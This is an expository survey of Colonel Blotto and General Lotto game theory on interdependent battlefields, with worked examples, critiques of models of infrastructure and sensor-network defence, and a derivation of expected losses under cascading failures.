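# Colonel Blotto Games on Interdependent Battlefields

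## Blotto games and what it means for battlefields to be linked

In a Colonel Blotto game, two players divide limited resources among several battlefields. They choose their allocations simultaneously, and whoever sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it. Game theorists have used the game to model military campaigns, elections in which each state is a battlefield, patent races, and the defence of computer networks and power grids.

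Most of the theory treats battlefields as independent, meaning that the outcome on one does not affect the value of another. But in a power grid, a failed transmission line can bring down others, no matter how well they are guarded. A smaller literature therefore studies linked battlefields, and its results do not obviously agree. All of them use the game without links as their benchmark. In that game, a defender with budget X faces an attacker with budget Y on n battlefields, and the defender wins ties.

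### Why a fixed allocation fails

Suppose the defender has X = 10, the attacker has Y = 5, and each of three battlefields is worth a third of the total. The defender would need 5 on each battlefield, or 15 in all, to be certain of holding all three. With only 10, the defender must leave some battlefield with at most 10/3, and an attacker who foresees the allocation can send all 5 there and win at least a third of the value. Similarly, a defender who foresees a fixed attack can match it unit for unit and lose nothing. So for any pair of fixed allocations, at least one player would want to change.

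The defender can do better with a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over allocations from which a player draws the one to use. Suppose the defender picks one battlefield at random, puts 5 on it, and splits the other 5 between the remaining two at a point drawn uniformly. Any given battlefield then has the full 5 with probability 1/3, and otherwise an amount uniform between 0 and 5. An attacking force of size y, up to 5, wins there with probability 2y/15. This probability is proportional to y, so the attacker's 5 units win two-thirds of a battlefield on average however they are divided. Randomising therefore reduces the defender's worst-case expected loss from 1/3 to 2/9 of the total value.

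The attacker leaves one randomly chosen battlefield alone and splits its 5 units uniformly at random between the other two. A defending force of size x, up to 5, then holds its battlefield with probability 1/3 + 2x/15. The defender's 10 units therefore hold at most 7/3 of the three battlefields on average, and the attacker wins at least 2/9 of the total value on average, whatever the defender does. Since the defender can also limit the attacker to 2/9, neither side can improve by changing only its own strategy. Roberson's (2010) formula for this range of budgets, in *Errata*, also gives 2/9.

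The two guarantees can be equal because the game is constant-sum. The payoffs always add up to the total value, so whatever one player gains the other loses. Paarporn and Marden (2026) explain in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* that in such games a player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium and equals the maxmin value, the most that the player can secure on average against any opponent. A defender who plays the equilibrium strategy therefore doesn't need to predict what the attacker will do, and the attacker's mistakes can only help the defender. The equality of the guarantees needs proof because payoffs jump where two allocations tie. Bichler and Ghosh (2026) point out in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* that the general theorems earlier papers relied on can fail to apply here, and they prove the equality directly.

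### A century of partial solutions

The French mathematician Émile Borel described the game in 1921, several years before John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem that the guarantee reading relies on. According to Paarporn and Marden, Borel solved the game for equal budgets and three battlefields of equal value.

The colonel himself arrived in 1950, in a memorandum for the US Air Force. In it Gross and Wagner (1950), in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, had Blotto and an enemy fight over hills of different value. They solved every case with two hills, the case of three hills with equal forces, and the case of any number of equally valuable hills with equal forces. Their solution for three hills is a piece of geometry. Blotto draws a triangle whose sides are proportional to the values of the hills, inscribes a circle, and raises a hemisphere on it. He picks a point uniformly on the hemisphere's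 surface and drops it straight down into the triangle. Lines from that point to the corners cut the triangle into three smaller ones, and he divides his forces in proportion to their areas. (If one hill is worth more than the other two together no such triangle exists, and he sends everything to that hill.)

The construction works because of the distribution of force it produces on each hill, and no other property of the hemisphere matters. With equal hills, the force on each is uniformly distributed between zero and two-thirds of the budget. A rival with an equal budget who sends a fraction y of it to a hill wins that hill with probability at most 3y/2, so the whole budget wins at most one and a half hills on average, which is half the total value. Gross and Wagner also found solutions shaped like hexagons and snowflakes, and Weinstein's *Two Notes on the Blotto Game* adds one that is simpler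 to describe and has the same uniform distribution on each hill.

The game proved much harder to solve with unequal budgets. For more than fifty years, the only such case with a solution was two battlefields. Then, in 2006, Roberson found the equilibrium payoffs for any two budgets over three or more battlefields of equal value. A player's expected payoff depends only on the distribution of force at each battlefield separately, but a player who has found good distributions for each one must still find a way to draw from all of them at once so that the total always stays within the budget.

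### The General Lotto game

The General Lotto game removes that difficulty by asking less of the budget, which need hold only on average. A player may overspend on one draw if it underspends on others. Hart (2008), in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*, introduced the game under this name for whole-number allocations and used it as a step towards solving Blotto games. Most of the work on linked battlefields now starts from the version with divisible resources, because its solution is short and exact. When the total value is 1, the defender's equilibrium payoff is

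- 1 − Y/(2X) if X ≥ Y,
- X/(2Y) if X < Y,

and the attacker gets the rest.

*Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015) shows that when X ≥ Y and each battlefield i has the same value v_i for both players, the equilibrium distributions at each battlefield are unique. The defender places on battlefield i an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 2Xv_i. The attacker places nothing there with probability 1 − Y/X, and otherwise draws from the same distribution. So the richer side covers every battlefield with varying amounts, while the poorer side gives up some at random to compete on the others. When Y exceeds X, the roles reverse and the defender leaves some battlefields empty.

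With X = 10 and Y = 5, the formula gives the defender 3/4, which we can check directly. Against the defender's uniform draw, an attacking force y_i wins battlefield i with probability at most y_i/(20v_i). Since the battlefield is worth v_i, the attack earns at most y_i/20 on average, regardless of v_i. The attacker's five units therefore earn at most 1/4 however they are divided, so the defender gets at least 3/4. The attacker's strategy leaves each battlefield unattacked half the time, which gives the defender 1/2. When the attacker does send force, a defending force x_i holds the battlefield with probability at most x_i/(20v_i). The defender's ten units therefore add at most half of 10/20, or 1/4, so the defender gets at most 3/4.

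Because v_i cancels, only the ratio of the budgets and the total value matter when battlefields are independent. A player with ten units against an opponent's five expects to win three-quarters of the value, whether there are three equal battlefields, three hundred, or one rich battlefield and many poor ones. Kovenock and Roberson explain this by the implicit price that a budget puts on force. Each player acts as if every battlefield were an auction at that price, where both bidders pay and only the higher one wins, so it allocates force to each battlefield in proportion to the value there. This result requires both players to agree on the values. When they disagree, the same game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. Any claim that the number or layout of targets matters to a defender must therefore depend on something that the independent game leaves out.

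For n battlefields of equal value, the Lotto game and the game with hard budgets have identical payoffs as long as the smaller budget is at least 2/n of the larger. With budgets of 10 and 5, that means four battlefields or more. Where the payoffs differ, the weaker side does better in the Lotto game. With three battlefields, the attacker gets 1/4 in the Lotto game but, as calculated earlier, 2/9 with a hard budget. This is because the Lotto attacker sometimes sends as much as 20/3 to a single battlefield, which a player with a hard budget of 5 cannot do.

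Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic (2022), in *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings*, found that when battlefields have unequal values, the Lotto distributions fit within hard budgets if and only if no battlefield's share of the total value exceeds half the ratio of the smaller budget to the larger. If Y is the smaller budget and X the larger, the condition is v_i ≤ Y/(2X), which ensures that the attacker's largest draw, 2Xv_i, does not exceed its budget, Y. With budgets of 10 and 5, no battlefield may be worth more than a quarter of the total. There is no general formula for cases that violate this condition, but Bichler and Ghosh give an algorithm that approximates an equilibrium as closely as desired, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy.

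Paarporn and Marden consider the Lotto game an accurate approximation for about ten or more battlefields. This is reasonable when budgets are similar but overstates the accuracy when they are lopsided. With ten equal battlefields, a defender with a hard budget of 10 can match an attacker's entire budget of 1 on every battlefield and lose nothing, whereas the Lotto formula still gives the attacker a twentieth of the value.

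### How a battlefield changes hands

The rule used so far, in which the larger force always wins a battlefield, is called the auction rule. It is one example of a contest success function, which turns the two sides' allocations at a battlefield into each side's chance of winning it. The main alternative is the Tullock rule, under which a side's chance of winning rises with its share of the total effort. In the simplest form, a defending force x holds against an attacking force y with probability x/(x + y), as in a lottery where each unit of force counts as one ticket. A more general form raises both forces to a power r before comparing them. A small r makes the outcome mostly luck, and as r grows the rule approaches the auction rule.

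Under the lottery rule, players do not need to randomise. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) describes Friedman's 1958 result that both players spread their budgets in proportion to the values of the battlefields, and the defender keeps X/(X + Y) of the total value. An extra unit on a battlefield slightly raises the chance of winning it instead of suddenly deciding the outcome, so an opponent cannot exploit a predictable allocation. With budgets of 10 against 5, the defender keeps 2/3 of the value, less than the 3/4 it keeps under the auction rule, because the side that spends less on a battlefield can still win it. The defender's payoff again depends only on the budget ratio and the total value. The independence result therefore holds under both rules, though the effect of links may depend on which rule applies.

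### What can cross a link

Even the classic game links its battlefields, because a unit spent on one is unavailable to the others. Kovenock and Roberson explain in their survey that if a player's benefits and costs are both simple sums over battlefields, each battlefield is a separate contest that can be solved on its own. A budget breaks the condition on costs. The links discussed here go beyond the budget and differ in what passes between battlefields: damage, a condition for success, or effort.

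Damage crosses a link when the loss of battlefield i also harms battlefield j. A list of battlefield values cannot describe this damage. Shubik and Weber's *Systems Defense Games* uses a function v(S), the value left in a system when the defender holds only the set S of its nodes. The loss function L(S) is the total damage to the defender, including knock-on damage, when the attacker captures exactly the set S. If N is the set of all battlefields, then L(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S), where N∖S is the set the defender still holds. The stand-alone loss of battlefield i is L({i}), the damage when i alone falls, and Φ is the sum of these losses over all battlefields. The classic game is the special case in which L is additive, meaning that the loss from any set is the sum of the stand-alone losses in it.

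Suppose a substation, a hospital and a depot are worth 4 each, and the hospital loses half its value when the substation is down. The stand-alone losses are 6, 4 and 4, so their sum, Φ, is 14. An attacker who captures all three destroys only 12, because Φ counts half of the hospital's value twice. Now suppose two cables serve a system worth 12, and either can carry the whole load. Each has a stand-alone loss of zero, so Φ is also zero, but losing both destroys 12. Φ can therefore exceed the damage from total defeat when losses overlap, or fall below it when battlefields can substitute for one another.

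When L is not additive, it also matters which battlefields fall together. Suppose two battlefields each fall with probability 1/4. If each is worth 1/2 and the losses simply add, the expected loss is 1/4 whether they tend to fall together or separately. If losing either one ruins the whole system, worth 1, the expected loss is 1/4 when they always fall together and 1/2 when they never do. In this second case, the defender wants the losses to coincide and the attacker wants to spread them out. In the classic game, neither player has a reason to care which battlefields fall together, except to stay within budget.

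Battlefields i and j can also be linked by a condition for success, where holding i is useful only if j holds as well. Under a weakest-link objective, the defender succeeds only by holding every battlefield. Under a best-shot objective, a side succeeds by winning at least one battlefield of a set. A candidate who needs a majority of districts falls between these extremes, as does an operator who needs every node on at least one route from sender to receiver. The loss function can express all of these objectives. For a weakest-link defender of a system worth 1, L(S) is 1 for every set except the empty one, and in the Lotto game such a defender fares as if the attacker had n times its budget. At the other extreme, Shubik and Weber mention a network of doomsday devices, which keeps its full value as long as one device survives, so L(S) is zero unless every device is lost.

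Damage and conditions for success share a notation, but they suggest different views of a system. Damage models start with battlefields that each have their own value and add the harm that spreads between them, which tends to make some targets more valuable than others. In models with conditions for success, a single battlefield may have no value of its own, and only the state of the whole system counts. These models tend to make combinations of battlefields valuable, so it may be hard to say what any one target is worth.

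In an effort spillover, force at battlefield i also counts, in part or in full, at battlefield j. This changes the odds at each battlefield but not L. Kovenock and Roberson's survey treats the extreme case, in which an investment in infrastructure, such as a command centre, adds the same force I to every battlefield. Their players have no fixed budgets and pay for force as they use it, and the auction rule applies. Only one player can buy the infrastructure, at a cost c below the nI that the same coverage would cost piece by piece. In the equilibrium they construct, that player earns the saving, nI − c, and the other earns nothing. The link also makes the other player's forces on the different battlefields rise and fall together. Here the link favours its owner, who could be an attacker or a defender.

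It is less clear which side benefits from links that involve damage or conditions. If losses added up, a defender with the larger budget would expect to lose Φ·Y/(2X) in the Lotto game, and the pattern of links would matter only through Φ. The dispute is over whether real links change equilibrium payoffs beyond this, and if so, in whose favour. A link could let the attacker destroy a great deal with few resources, or it could help the defender see which battlefields to protect, and these effects might cancel when both sides know about the link.

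## The view that a link adds to the value of a target

The simplest way to handle a link is to keep the classic game and change the values of the battlefields. If losing a substation also cuts power to a hospital, the substation is worth more, and the players compete for the battlefields at their new values as if they were independent. Ferdowsi, Saad and colleagues (2017) developed this idea for city systems, such as the power grid or transport network, in *A Colonel Blotto Game for Interdependence-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems Security in Smart Cities*.

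Their model gives each of the system's n physical nodes a separate computer, or cyber node, that controls it. The cyber nodes are the battlefields. The attacker spends a budget Y on malware, and the defender spends a budget X, at least as large as Y, on firewalls and antivirus software. Before links are counted, node i has the value h_i, its share of all the contact between people and the system, and these shares add up to 1. The authors use population as a guide to the shares, so a node in the city centre has a higher value than one in the suburbs.

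### How a failure spreads

The physical system carries a load, such as electricity or cars, outwards from a reference node. When node i fails, the authors delete every flow into and out of it. If node j drew on node i, its remaining supply lines make up the shortage in proportion to their spare capacity, or all run full if their combined spare capacity is too small. The printed equations for this step contain errors, including one that counts the missing flow twice at a node whose inflow and outflow balance, but the intended rule is clear enough. The authors apply the rule to the nodes directly connected to node i and then to the neighbours of those nodes. They stop there because they assume that distance protects the rest of the physical system.

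The physical effect e_ji is the fraction of its flow that node j loses when node i fails. Suppose j receives 6 units from i and 4 from another node k, over a line that can carry 7. If i fails, the line from k carries its full 7 units and j receives 7 instead of 10, so e_ji = 0.3. If the line from k could carry 10, j would lose nothing and e_ji would be zero.

The failure of a cyber node can affect every other cyber node, however distant. "Colonel Blotto Games on Interdependent Battlefields" measures this effect by the detours that messages must take. It adds up the lengths of the shortest paths from node j to every other node, removes node i, and adds them up again. The cyber effect t_ji is the proportional increase in this sum, plus a constant t⁰ for the extra computing that each surviving node must do. For example, if six computers form a ring, the shortest paths from the first to the other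 five have lengths 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 9. Without the second computer, messages to the third must travel the other way around the ring, and the four remaining paths add up to 10. The effect on the first computer is therefore 1/9 + t⁰.

After putting both effects on a common scale, written e′ and t′, the authors combine them into a single measure of how badly the failure of i hurts j:

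- v_ji = αe′_ji + βt′_ji, where α and β are positive and α + β = 1.

The adjusted value of node i is then its own value plus the part of every other node's value that its failure destroys, divided by the sum of these amounts over all nodes:

- g_i = (h_i + Σ v_ji h_j) / Φ, where the sum runs over all nodes j other than i.

The numerator is the stand-alone loss L({i}), and the denominator is Φ. The paper gives no method for choosing α and β or for scaling the two effects, so two analysts could get different values for the same network.

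For example, a system might have three nodes: a substation with h = 0.3, a city centre with h = 0.4 and a suburb with h = 0.3, with α = β = 1/2. If the substation fails, the scaled effects on the centre are e′ = 0.6 and t′ = 0.2, which gives v = 0.4. The scaled effects on the suburb are e′ = 0.4 and t′ = 0.2, which gives v = 0.3. Failure of the centre or the suburb does not harm any other node. The stand-alone loss of the substation is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.55, and Φ is 1.25.

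| Node | h_i | Stand-alone loss | g_i | Defender's average force, no links | Defender's average force, links known to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substation | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| City centre | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Suburb | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The last two columns give the equilibrium of the General Lotto game with X = 10 and Y = 5.

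### What changes when both sides know the links

Once both players value the nodes at g_i, they are playing an ordinary Lotto game with new weights. Its payoffs depend only on the budgets and the total value, which is still 1, so the defender keeps 1 − Y/(2X), the same as without links. Ferdowsi and colleagues state the same payoffs for an attacker with complete information. They find a gain for the defender only when the attacker doesn't know the links.

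The links don't change the chance that any particular node falls either. With budgets of 10 and 5, the attacker strikes each node half the time and wins half of those contests, so the substation, the centre and the suburb each fall with probability 1/4. The links lead the defender to guard the substation more heavily, but the attacker also sends more force there, and the two changes cancel.

The allocation does change. In the example, the substation's share of the defender's budget rises from 30 to 44 per cent, and the shares of the centre and the suburb fall, although neither place has changed. In general, a node's share rises only if the harm it spreads, relative to its own value, is greater than the network average. If every node spread harm in proportion to its own value, all the stand-alone losses would grow by the same factor and the allocation would not change. Links can also make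 the nodes' adjusted values more equal. In simulations of a nine-node network, Ferdowsi and colleagues found that these values moved towards 1/9 each as the lines filled up. Fuller lines have less spare capacity, so more failures spread.

The normalised payoff is a share of the total value at stake, and links may increase that total. If we take the stand-alone losses at face value and add them up, the defender expects to lose Φ·Y/(2X). Links raise this loss by a quarter, from 0.25 to 0.3125, but the normalised payoff is 3/4 in both cases. An operator who used it to compare two designs would see no difference between a network that confines failures and one that spreads them. The finding that links do not change the payoff therefore comes partly from dividing by Φ.

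The authors also require each player to spend exactly its budget, but they take their solution from the Lotto game. By the condition of Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic, the two games have matching solutions only if no node holds a share of the value above Y/(2X). In the nine-node study, the defender has 2.5 times the attacker's budget, so the limit is 0.2. The reference node holds 4/15 of the value, or about 0.27, before any adjustment. The reported payoff of 0.8 for the network without links is therefore the payoff of the Lotto game, and the payoff with hard budgets may be different.

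### The same damage counted twice

The main objection to this approach is that Φ counts overlapping losses twice, as in the earlier example of the substation, the hospital and the depot. If h = (0.7, 0.3) and the failure of node 1 always brings down node 2, the stand-alone loss of node 1 is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 and that of node 2 is 0.3. Φ is therefore 1.3, although the whole system is worth only 1.

Ferdowsi and colleagues analyse a case of this kind themselves, in which the most valuable node brings down the least valuable one, worth h_l. The losses there add up to 1 + h_l, and the authors divide by that sum without discussing where the extra h_l comes from. Dividing makes the weights add up to 1 but leaves the error in place, as we can see by comparing the weights with the value that actually survives in the two-node system:

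| Nodes the defender holds | Value that survives | Defender's payoff in the reweighted game |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Node 1 only | 0.7 | 0.77 |
| Node 2 only | 0 | 0.23 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

A defender who holds only node 2 receives almost a quarter of the total, even though that node no longer works. The weights also understate the loss of node 1, since its capture ruins everything but the defender loses only 0.77. Without the division, the loss of either node alone is correctly valued, at 1 for node 1 and 0.3 for node 2, but the loss of both is wrongly counted as 1.3. No scaling gets all the cases right, because the harm from losing node 2 depends on whether the defender still holds node 1.

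The harm from double counting depends on how often linked nodes fall together, and there is none if they never do. But a strong attacker will often take both. If the attacker has ten times the defender's budget, each node falls with probability 0.95, and the predicted loss is 1.3 × 0.95, or about 1.24, which is impossible because it is more than the system is worth. In this example, the predicted loss exceeds the system's value once the attacker has about 2.2 times the defender's budget.

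The error grows with the number of links. In a system of three equal nodes where losing any one brings down the other two, each stand-alone loss is 1, so Φ is 3 and every weight is 1/3. If the defender has a budget of 10 and the attacker 5, the defender loses 1/4 of the total in the reweighted game, or 3/4 of the system's value once the scaling is undone. But the defender has a weakest-link objective, because it keeps something only by holding all three nodes. It therefore fares as if the attacker's budget were tripled to 15, and expects to lose 2/3 of the value. The normalised figure of 1/4 is far too low, and the unscaled figure of 3/4 is somewhat too high.

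Reweighting can also undervalue targets that back each other up. If node j's two suppliers, i and k, could each provide all 10 units, neither would get any extra weight for supplying j, although losing both would leave j with nothing.

Sometimes, though, a network does reduce exactly to a set of weights. *Strategic Resource Allocation for Competitive Influence in Social Networks* (Masucci and Silva, 2014) presents an earlier Blotto game of this type from marketing, in which two firms with equal budgets compete for customers who influence one another. Opinions spread by the voter model, in which people repeatedly copy a randomly chosen contact. In the long run, a customer's weight is proportional to their number of contacts. Suppose one person knows four others, who sit in a circle around them and also know their two neighbours. The person in the middle has four contacts and each of the others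 has three, which adds up to 16. The person in the middle therefore has a weight of 4/16, or 1/4, and each of the others has 3/16. If nobody influenced anybody, all five would have a weight of 1/5.

These weights add up to 1 without any correction. Under the voter model, each customer's final choice traces back through a chain of copying to the first choice of exactly one person. The influence of the five people therefore divides up a fixed total, and a firm's expected share of the market is the sum of the weights it has won. Weights based on failures don't divide up a fixed total, because two captured substations may each be enough to black out the same hospital, and each is then counted as causing the whole blackout.

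In other networks, no set of node weights can reproduce the payoff. *The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games* (2023) describes three nodes in a line, where the defender gets value only from the two connections and a connection works only if the defender holds both of its ends. The defender earns nothing by holding only the two outer nodes or only the middle one. If the payoff were a sum of node weights, all three weights would therefore have to be zero, but a defender who holds all three nodes gets the full value. Paarporn and Marden accordingly model links by changing the players' objective rather than the node weights.

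### Sensors in power, gas and water systems

The fullest application of the approach uses engineering equations instead of a network diagram. In *Colonel Blotto Game for Secure State Estimation in Interdependent Critical Infrastructure* (2017), Ferdowsi, Saad and Mandayam argue that a graph leaves out too much of how real infrastructure works. Their paper, published in the IEEE Internet of Things Journal in 2021, models a city's power, gas and water networks as one dynamic system. Some generators burn gas and others need water for cooling, while the gas compressors and water pumps run on electricity. When the researchers raised the demand on one generator in a simulation, conditions in the gas and water pipelines also changed.

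Here the attacker targets information. The operator can't observe the whole system and estimates its state with a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines noisy measurements with a model's predictions. The battlefields are the clusters of sensors that supply the measurements. An attacker who captures a cluster can falsify its readings, but only by amounts small enough to avoid setting off an alarm. The value φ_i of a cluster is the largest estimation error the attacker can cause through it without setting off the alarm, with each part of the error squared and weighted by its importance. This value already includes the effect of the links, because a false reading from a gas pipe also distorts the operator's estimate for the generators that burn the gas.

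The game is then the same as before. Both players know the values, which the authors scale to add up to 1, and the equilibrium is that of the Lotto game. If the defender has the larger budget, the expected error is (Y/(2X))·Σφ_i, so here the authors give the absolute loss as well as the normalised payoff.

Their case study has ten generators, six that burn gas and four that need water, along with 11 gas pipelines, 11 water pipelines and 32 sensor clusters. The attacker had a fifth of the defender's budget and captured an average of 11 per cent of the clusters over 50 runs; the prediction was 10 per cent. In an earlier version of the paper, Ferdowsi and colleagues put the most valuable cluster's share at about 6.6 per cent. This is below the 10 per cent limit for these budgets, so the Lotto solution should also hold with hard budgets, unlike in the nine-node network. When they raised the attacker's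 budget from a twentieth of the defender's to a half, the error in the estimated frequency of one generator rose tenfold, as the formula predicts.

These results support the Lotto solution but provide little evidence about links. In equilibrium, each cluster falls with probability Y/(2X) whatever its weight, so a simulation would produce about the same capture rate with any set of values. The paper also finds that a defender who randomises does at least 50 per cent better than one who divides the budget in fixed proportion to the values. This too provides little evidence about links, because an attacker can exploit a predictable allocation whether or not the battlefields are linked.

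Ferdowsi and colleagues also ask what happens if the defender protects only one of the three networks. If that network holds a share κ of the total value, they calculate that the attacker's expected share rises from Y/(2X) to κY/(2X) + (1 − κ)/2. In the case study, the gas network has κ = 0.38, and with Y/X = 1/4 the attacker's share rises from 0.125 to about 0.36, a factor of 2.86. In the simulation, the error in one measure of a gas pipeline's state rose from 0.18 to 0.47, a factor of 2.6, which they regard as close to the theory.

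This calculation probably understates the danger. It assumes that the attacker sends nothing to the undefended clusters and ties on each, which gives the attacker half their value. But an attacker could win all of them with a tiny force on each. The attacker's share would then be κY/(2X) + 1 − κ, or about 0.67, more than five times the share when the defender protects everything. The two factors that the authors compare also measure different things, since the theoretical factor covers the error in the whole system and the simulated one covers a single pipeline.

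More importantly, the formula doesn't depend on links. A defender who left 62 per cent of the value unguarded would do just as badly if the three networks were not linked. The simulated pipeline is better evidence. There, the defender had moved the whole budget to the gas sensors, and the estimate of the gas pipeline still got worse, because the attacker could distort it through sensors in the other networks. So even an operator who cares only about gas has a reason to guard the power and water sensors.

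The sensor model also has a double-counting problem. The authors calculate each φ_i as if the attacker had captured only that cluster and could use the entire alarm limit through it. An attacker who holds two clusters must keep the combined falsehood under the same limit. In the simplest case, where the effects of the two clusters don't interact and a single limit constrains both, the attacker does best to use the whole limit on the more valuable cluster, so the damage is the larger of the two values, not their sum. The paper's first theorem provides what is needed to correct this, since it gives the largest undetected error for any set of captured sensors. This is effectively a loss function L(S), but the authors use it only for one cluster at a time.

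## The view that links multiply what one breach can destroy

An analyst can put a value on whatever part of the system survives, instead of giving each node a new weight. Shubik and Weber did this in 1981 with telephone networks, early-warning systems and power grids in mind. Such systems can lose a few components and keep working, but they fail altogether once losses pass some critical level. Their function v(S), the value left when the defender holds only the set S, can take any form.

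Given the forces sent to each target, the battles at different targets are independent. The defender's expected payoff is the sum, over every possible set S of surviving targets, of v(S) times the probability that exactly S survives. Shubik and Weber use a version of the Tullock rule in which a defending force x holds against an attacking force y with probability γxʳ/(γxʳ + (1 − γ)yʳ). Here γ is the target's natural hardness, the probability that it survives when the two forces are equal.

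When r is small enough, neither player needs to randomise, and both divide their forces in the same proportions. A target's share depends on how much it adds, on average, to the other surviving targets when each of them survives independently with probability t. Here t is the chance that a target holds when the full budgets X and Y meet there. This kind of average comes from cooperative game theory, where it measures the power of a voter or coalition member. Coughlin's *Pure strategy equilibria in a class of systems defense games* (1992) returns to the question of when such pure-strategy equilibria exist.

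Their example has three missile sites, of which any two make an adequate defence. All three are worth 4, sites 1 and 2 are worth 1, sites 1 and 3 are worth 2, sites 2 and 3 are worth 3, and a single site is worth nothing. The budgets are equal and each site survives with probability 1/2. Site 1 adds nothing if both others fall, 1 if only site 2 survives, 2 if only site 3 survives, and 1 if both survive. These cases are equally likely, so site 1 adds 1 on average. The same calculation gives 3/2 for site 2 and 2 for site 3. Each player divides its force in proportion to these averages, sending 2/9 to site 1, 3/9 to site 2 and 4/9 to site 3.

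The defender holds each site half the time but keeps only 1.25 of the 4 units of value on average. If the sites were independent and worth 4 in total, the defender would keep 2. The defender keeps less here because a surviving site is worthless without a partner.

The need for a partner also affects where to spend extra money on hardening. The first investment should go to site 3, but as site 3 becomes safer, sites 1 and 2 are more likely to have a surviving partner, so hardening them becomes more valuable. By Shubik and Weber's formulas, hardening site 2 becomes as worthwhile as hardening site 3 further once site 3's chance of survival has risen from 0.5 to about 0.58. If the sites were independent, hardening one would not change the benefit of hardening another.

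If targets almost always survive, t is close to 1, and a target's contribution is close to its stand-alone loss, v(N) − v(N∖{i}). In the example, the stand-alone losses are 1, 2 and 3, so site 1 would receive a sixth of the force instead of two-ninths. This suggests that the stand-alone losses Ferdowsi and colleagues use are good weights for a defender who rarely loses a node, but poor weights for one who often loses several. The same pattern appears under the auction rule, starting with the most fragile system possible.

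### When one breach is enough

A weakest-link defender loses the whole value of the system, here 1, if a single node falls. Kovenock and Roberson give the example of counterterrorism, where the loss of any one target may be enough for a spectacular attack. Paarporn and Marden state the defender's equilibrium payoff in the General Lotto game as

- 1 − nY/(2X) if X ≥ nY,
- X/(2nY) if X < nY.

This is the ordinary Lotto payoff against an attacker with n times the budget. If the defender has a budget of 10 and the attacker has 1, a defender with one node keeps 0.95 of the value on average. With four nodes it keeps 0.8, with ten 0.5, and with twenty 0.25. If the number of nodes doubles, the defender must double its budget to stay as secure.

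Both equilibrium strategies differ from those of the classic game. The defender draws one random amount and places that amount on each node, and the attacker sends everything to one randomly chosen node. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) gives these strategies for a more general game. With X = 10, Y = 1 and four nodes, the strategies reduce to the following.

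The defender draws an amount uniformly between 0 and 5 and puts that amount on each of the four nodes, which uses 10 units on average. An attacking force of y, up to 5, then breaches a node with probability y/5. Because the nodes have identical defenses, sending the same force to a second node doesn't make a breach more likely. Only the largest attacking force matters, and it cannot exceed the sum of the forces. With a budget of 1, the attacker therefore breaches at least one node with probability at most 1/5.

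The attacker does nothing 60 per cent of the time. Otherwise it picks one of the four nodes at random and sends a force drawn uniformly between 0 and 5, so it uses 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 unit on average. A defending force of x at the chosen node stops the attack with probability at most x/5. The defender has ten units, an average of 2.5 per node, and doesn't know which node the attacker will choose, so it stops at most half of the attacks. The chance of a breach is therefore at least 0.4 × 1/2 = 1/5, which matches the defender's guarantee.

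If the attacker's budget rises to 5, then nY = 20 exceeds X = 10 and the strategies change. The attacker always strikes, with a force drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. The defender leaves all four nodes empty half the time and otherwise places a common amount, drawn from the same range, on each. This lets the defender keep 1/4 of the value. If the defender instead decided separately for each node whether to leave it empty, it would cover all four only one time in sixteen, and an attacker could send a tiny force to each node and almost always find a gap.

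The theorem extends to systems that need several kinds of protection. In *Allocation of Heterogeneous Resources in General Lotto Games* (Paarporn, Aghajan and Marden, 2025), each player has a separate budget for each type of resource, and the defender must win on every type to hold a battlefield. The defender's payoff again has the ordinary Lotto form, but the sum of the budget ratios over all types replaces Y/X. If the attacker has a tenth of the defender's budget in one type and three-tenths in another, the sum is 0.4 and the defender keeps 0.8 of the value. The attacker again tries to win on only one type, so a large advantage in one resource does little for a defender who is weak in another.

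Versatile resources can remove much of this disadvantage. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn study a system that faces different types of attack, such as phishing and malware. If any one succeeds, the whole system is compromised. The attacker has a separate budget for each type, but some of the defender's resources work against more than one. In one example with two types, the attacker has 3 units for the first and 1 for the second. The defender has a specialist resource that works only against the first type, and a generalist resource that works at full strength against the second and at 80 per cent against the first.

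Suppose the defender has 3 specialist units and 20 generalist units. If the generalist units could be used only against the second type of attack, the defender would keep about 0.48 of the value. Under the formula, the defender should move about 60 per cent of them to the first type, which raises its payoff to about 0.82. The formula is provably exact for two types of attack. In a computed example with five types, the payoff the defender can guarantee was within 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the limit the attacker can impose.

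### An exact result for cascades

Most systems are less fragile than this. Losing a substation might black out a district without destroying the city, while losing a single house affects nobody else. The same methods give the expected loss for many such systems when the defender is strong enough. We derive this result here; it does not come from the papers above.

Let w_i be the stand-alone loss of node i, so that Φ is the sum of all the w_i. Suppose that L is subadditive, which here means that the damage from losing several nodes together never exceeds the sum of their stand-alone losses:

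- L(S) ≤ Σ w_i, where the sum runs over the nodes i in S.

This is true whenever capturing a node brings down a fixed set of other nodes, because a node that either of two captures would bring down can be lost only once. It is also true if each link passes on a failure with some fixed probability, independently of the other links. But it can be false if nodes back each other up.

For a subadditive L, the result is as follows.

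- If X ≥ nY, the defender's expected loss in the General Lotto game is exactly ΦY/(2X).

The proof gives each player a strategy that guarantees this figure. The defender places on each node i an amount x_i drawn uniformly between 0 and 2w_iX/Φ. The average at node i is w_iX/Φ, and these averages add up to X. An attacking force y_i captures node i with probability at most y_iΦ/(2w_iX). Multiplying this by the stand-alone loss w_i cancels the w_i, so the force contributes at most y_iΦ/(2X) to the sum of stand-alone losses. The attacker's forces total Y on average, so the expected sum is at most ΦY/(2X). By subadditivity, the actual damage can't exceed the sum.

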